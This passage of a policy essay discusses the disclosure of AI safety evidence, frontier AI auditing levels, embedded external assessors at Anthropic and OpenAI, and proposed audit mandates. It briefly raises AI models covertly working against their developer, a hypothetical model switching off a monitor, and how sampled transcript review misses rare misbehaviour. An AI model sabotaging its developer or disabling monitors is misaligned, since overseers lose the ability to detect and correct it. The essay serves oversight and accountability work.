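A rule could take some of that choice away, for example by requiring the summary to list every test on which a model did significantly worse than its predecessor. But if a company made 200 such comparisons and nothing had really changed, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would flag about ten differences, and about five of them would look like declines. Readers would soon ignore a list with five false alarms for every new model. A stricter threshold would help, though the company would still have a reason to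 run fewer comparisons. An outside assessor could write the summary instead.

Summaries do little to help readers who need to know what has changed since last year. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revised safety frameworks omit much of what changed, and SB 53 does not require a list of changes. A legislature could require a table giving the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change. The table would address the kind of inattention that cost Baxter's investors money, and it would take little effort to produce because software can find the differences.

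Listing every change seems safer than listing only those developers consider material. Developers could leave out an awkward change by judging it minor, and readers would have no way to recover it from the list. In a complete list, a weakened promise may sit between two corrected typos, but readers can sort the entries with software. An official archive would let them check that the list was complete.

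### Different versions for different readers

SB 53 and the EU's Code already use tiered disclosure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder for the evidence behind safety research, and a procedure for deciding what is too hazardous to publish. Navaie also calls for independent checks. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

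Tiered disclosure spares the public from long documents and keeps dangerous details away from attackers, but the public has to trust whoever sees the full version. If a risk is rated low in the published summary, outsiders cannot tell whether the confidential report supports that rating.

An independent reviewer can partly remedy this by reading both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report and publishing an opinion on the difference. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, publicly assessing the redactions, including how much they covered and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. Readers still cannot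 see what was redacted, but they no longer have to rely only on the company's word that it doesn't matter.

### Auditors and embedded assessors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose making this kind of expert reading routine. They argue that publishing more information cannot by itself justify trust in AI companies, because many relevant details are rightly confidential and require expertise to interpret. Auditors would see those details, check the company's claims and publish their conclusions, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the unredacted report.

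Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more internal information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It states that the upper two are not yet feasible. It also recommends that findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which could happen within weeks. Contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now do this kind of work and so have both experience of it and a stake in the idea.

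In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the companies then tried to keep strict control over what evaluators could publish, and were still trying on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

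Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Its reasoning is close to that of Brundage and colleagues. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it cannot publish everything relevant, so it shows evaluators the evidence and lets them report their conclusions. OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

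| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
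| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the three. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that METR's staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. But Anthropic does not give every evaluator these rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

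Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a model once switched off a monitor. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The terms appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements.

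*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because outsiders cannot test those models themselves. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce will also publish a record of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, which readers can check quickly to judge how far to trust the rest of what it publishes.

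OpenAI's other two agreements are narrower or less public. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Assessors who need permission

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. That removes one source of pressure, but a company may still refuse future access to an assessor who writes a harsh report. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and its September principles asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Both conditions are reasonable, since assessors could leak secrets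 and an unfixed flaw can help attackers, but they also give OpenAI some influence over the people who are supposed to judge it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the terms of the agreements make it easy for the company to hide things. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is a large gap because SB 53 makes those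 commitments enforceable.

Expert readers can be overloaded too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

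Reading a random sample of the transcripts that record what a model did does little to solve the overload problem, because assessors can easily miss rare misbehavior. Suppose they can read one in twenty transcripts. If the model misbehaved in only one transcript, they have a 95% chance of missing it. If it misbehaved in twenty, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Assessors therefore need good search tools, and someone has to check that the tools work.

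There are also few organisations to choose from. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public learns about two leading developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that, to protect secrets, METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. That makes it harder for the team to ask for help.

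### What a mandate would change

No law required either company to give these assessors access, and either could decline to renew the arrangement after an embarrassing report. Six companies that signed September's non-binding White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

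Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, under two new California laws, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register and may not review their own earlier work. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their legal liability. Random Lengths News reported that Newsom's September order asked experts to consider requiring developers to have their frameworks and risk assessments verified, and placing verifiers inside developers' offices. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require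 independent audits of AI models*.

A mandate would matter most for developers that would never invite an assessor. It could also set a minimum scope for assessments, including whether a company followed its own framework, and give every assessor the same right to publish. Assessors would no longer have to give up that right to get access, and readers could compare their reports more easily.

It would not make auditors independent if developers still chose and paid them. Nonprofits probably cannot audit every large developer every year for free, so someone will have to pay. Even if the fee cannot depend on the findings, as in Illinois, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

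They also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality. If audits become mandatory before there are enough good auditors, developers will have to hire bad ones. The first test will come in Illinois, where yearly audits begin in 2028.
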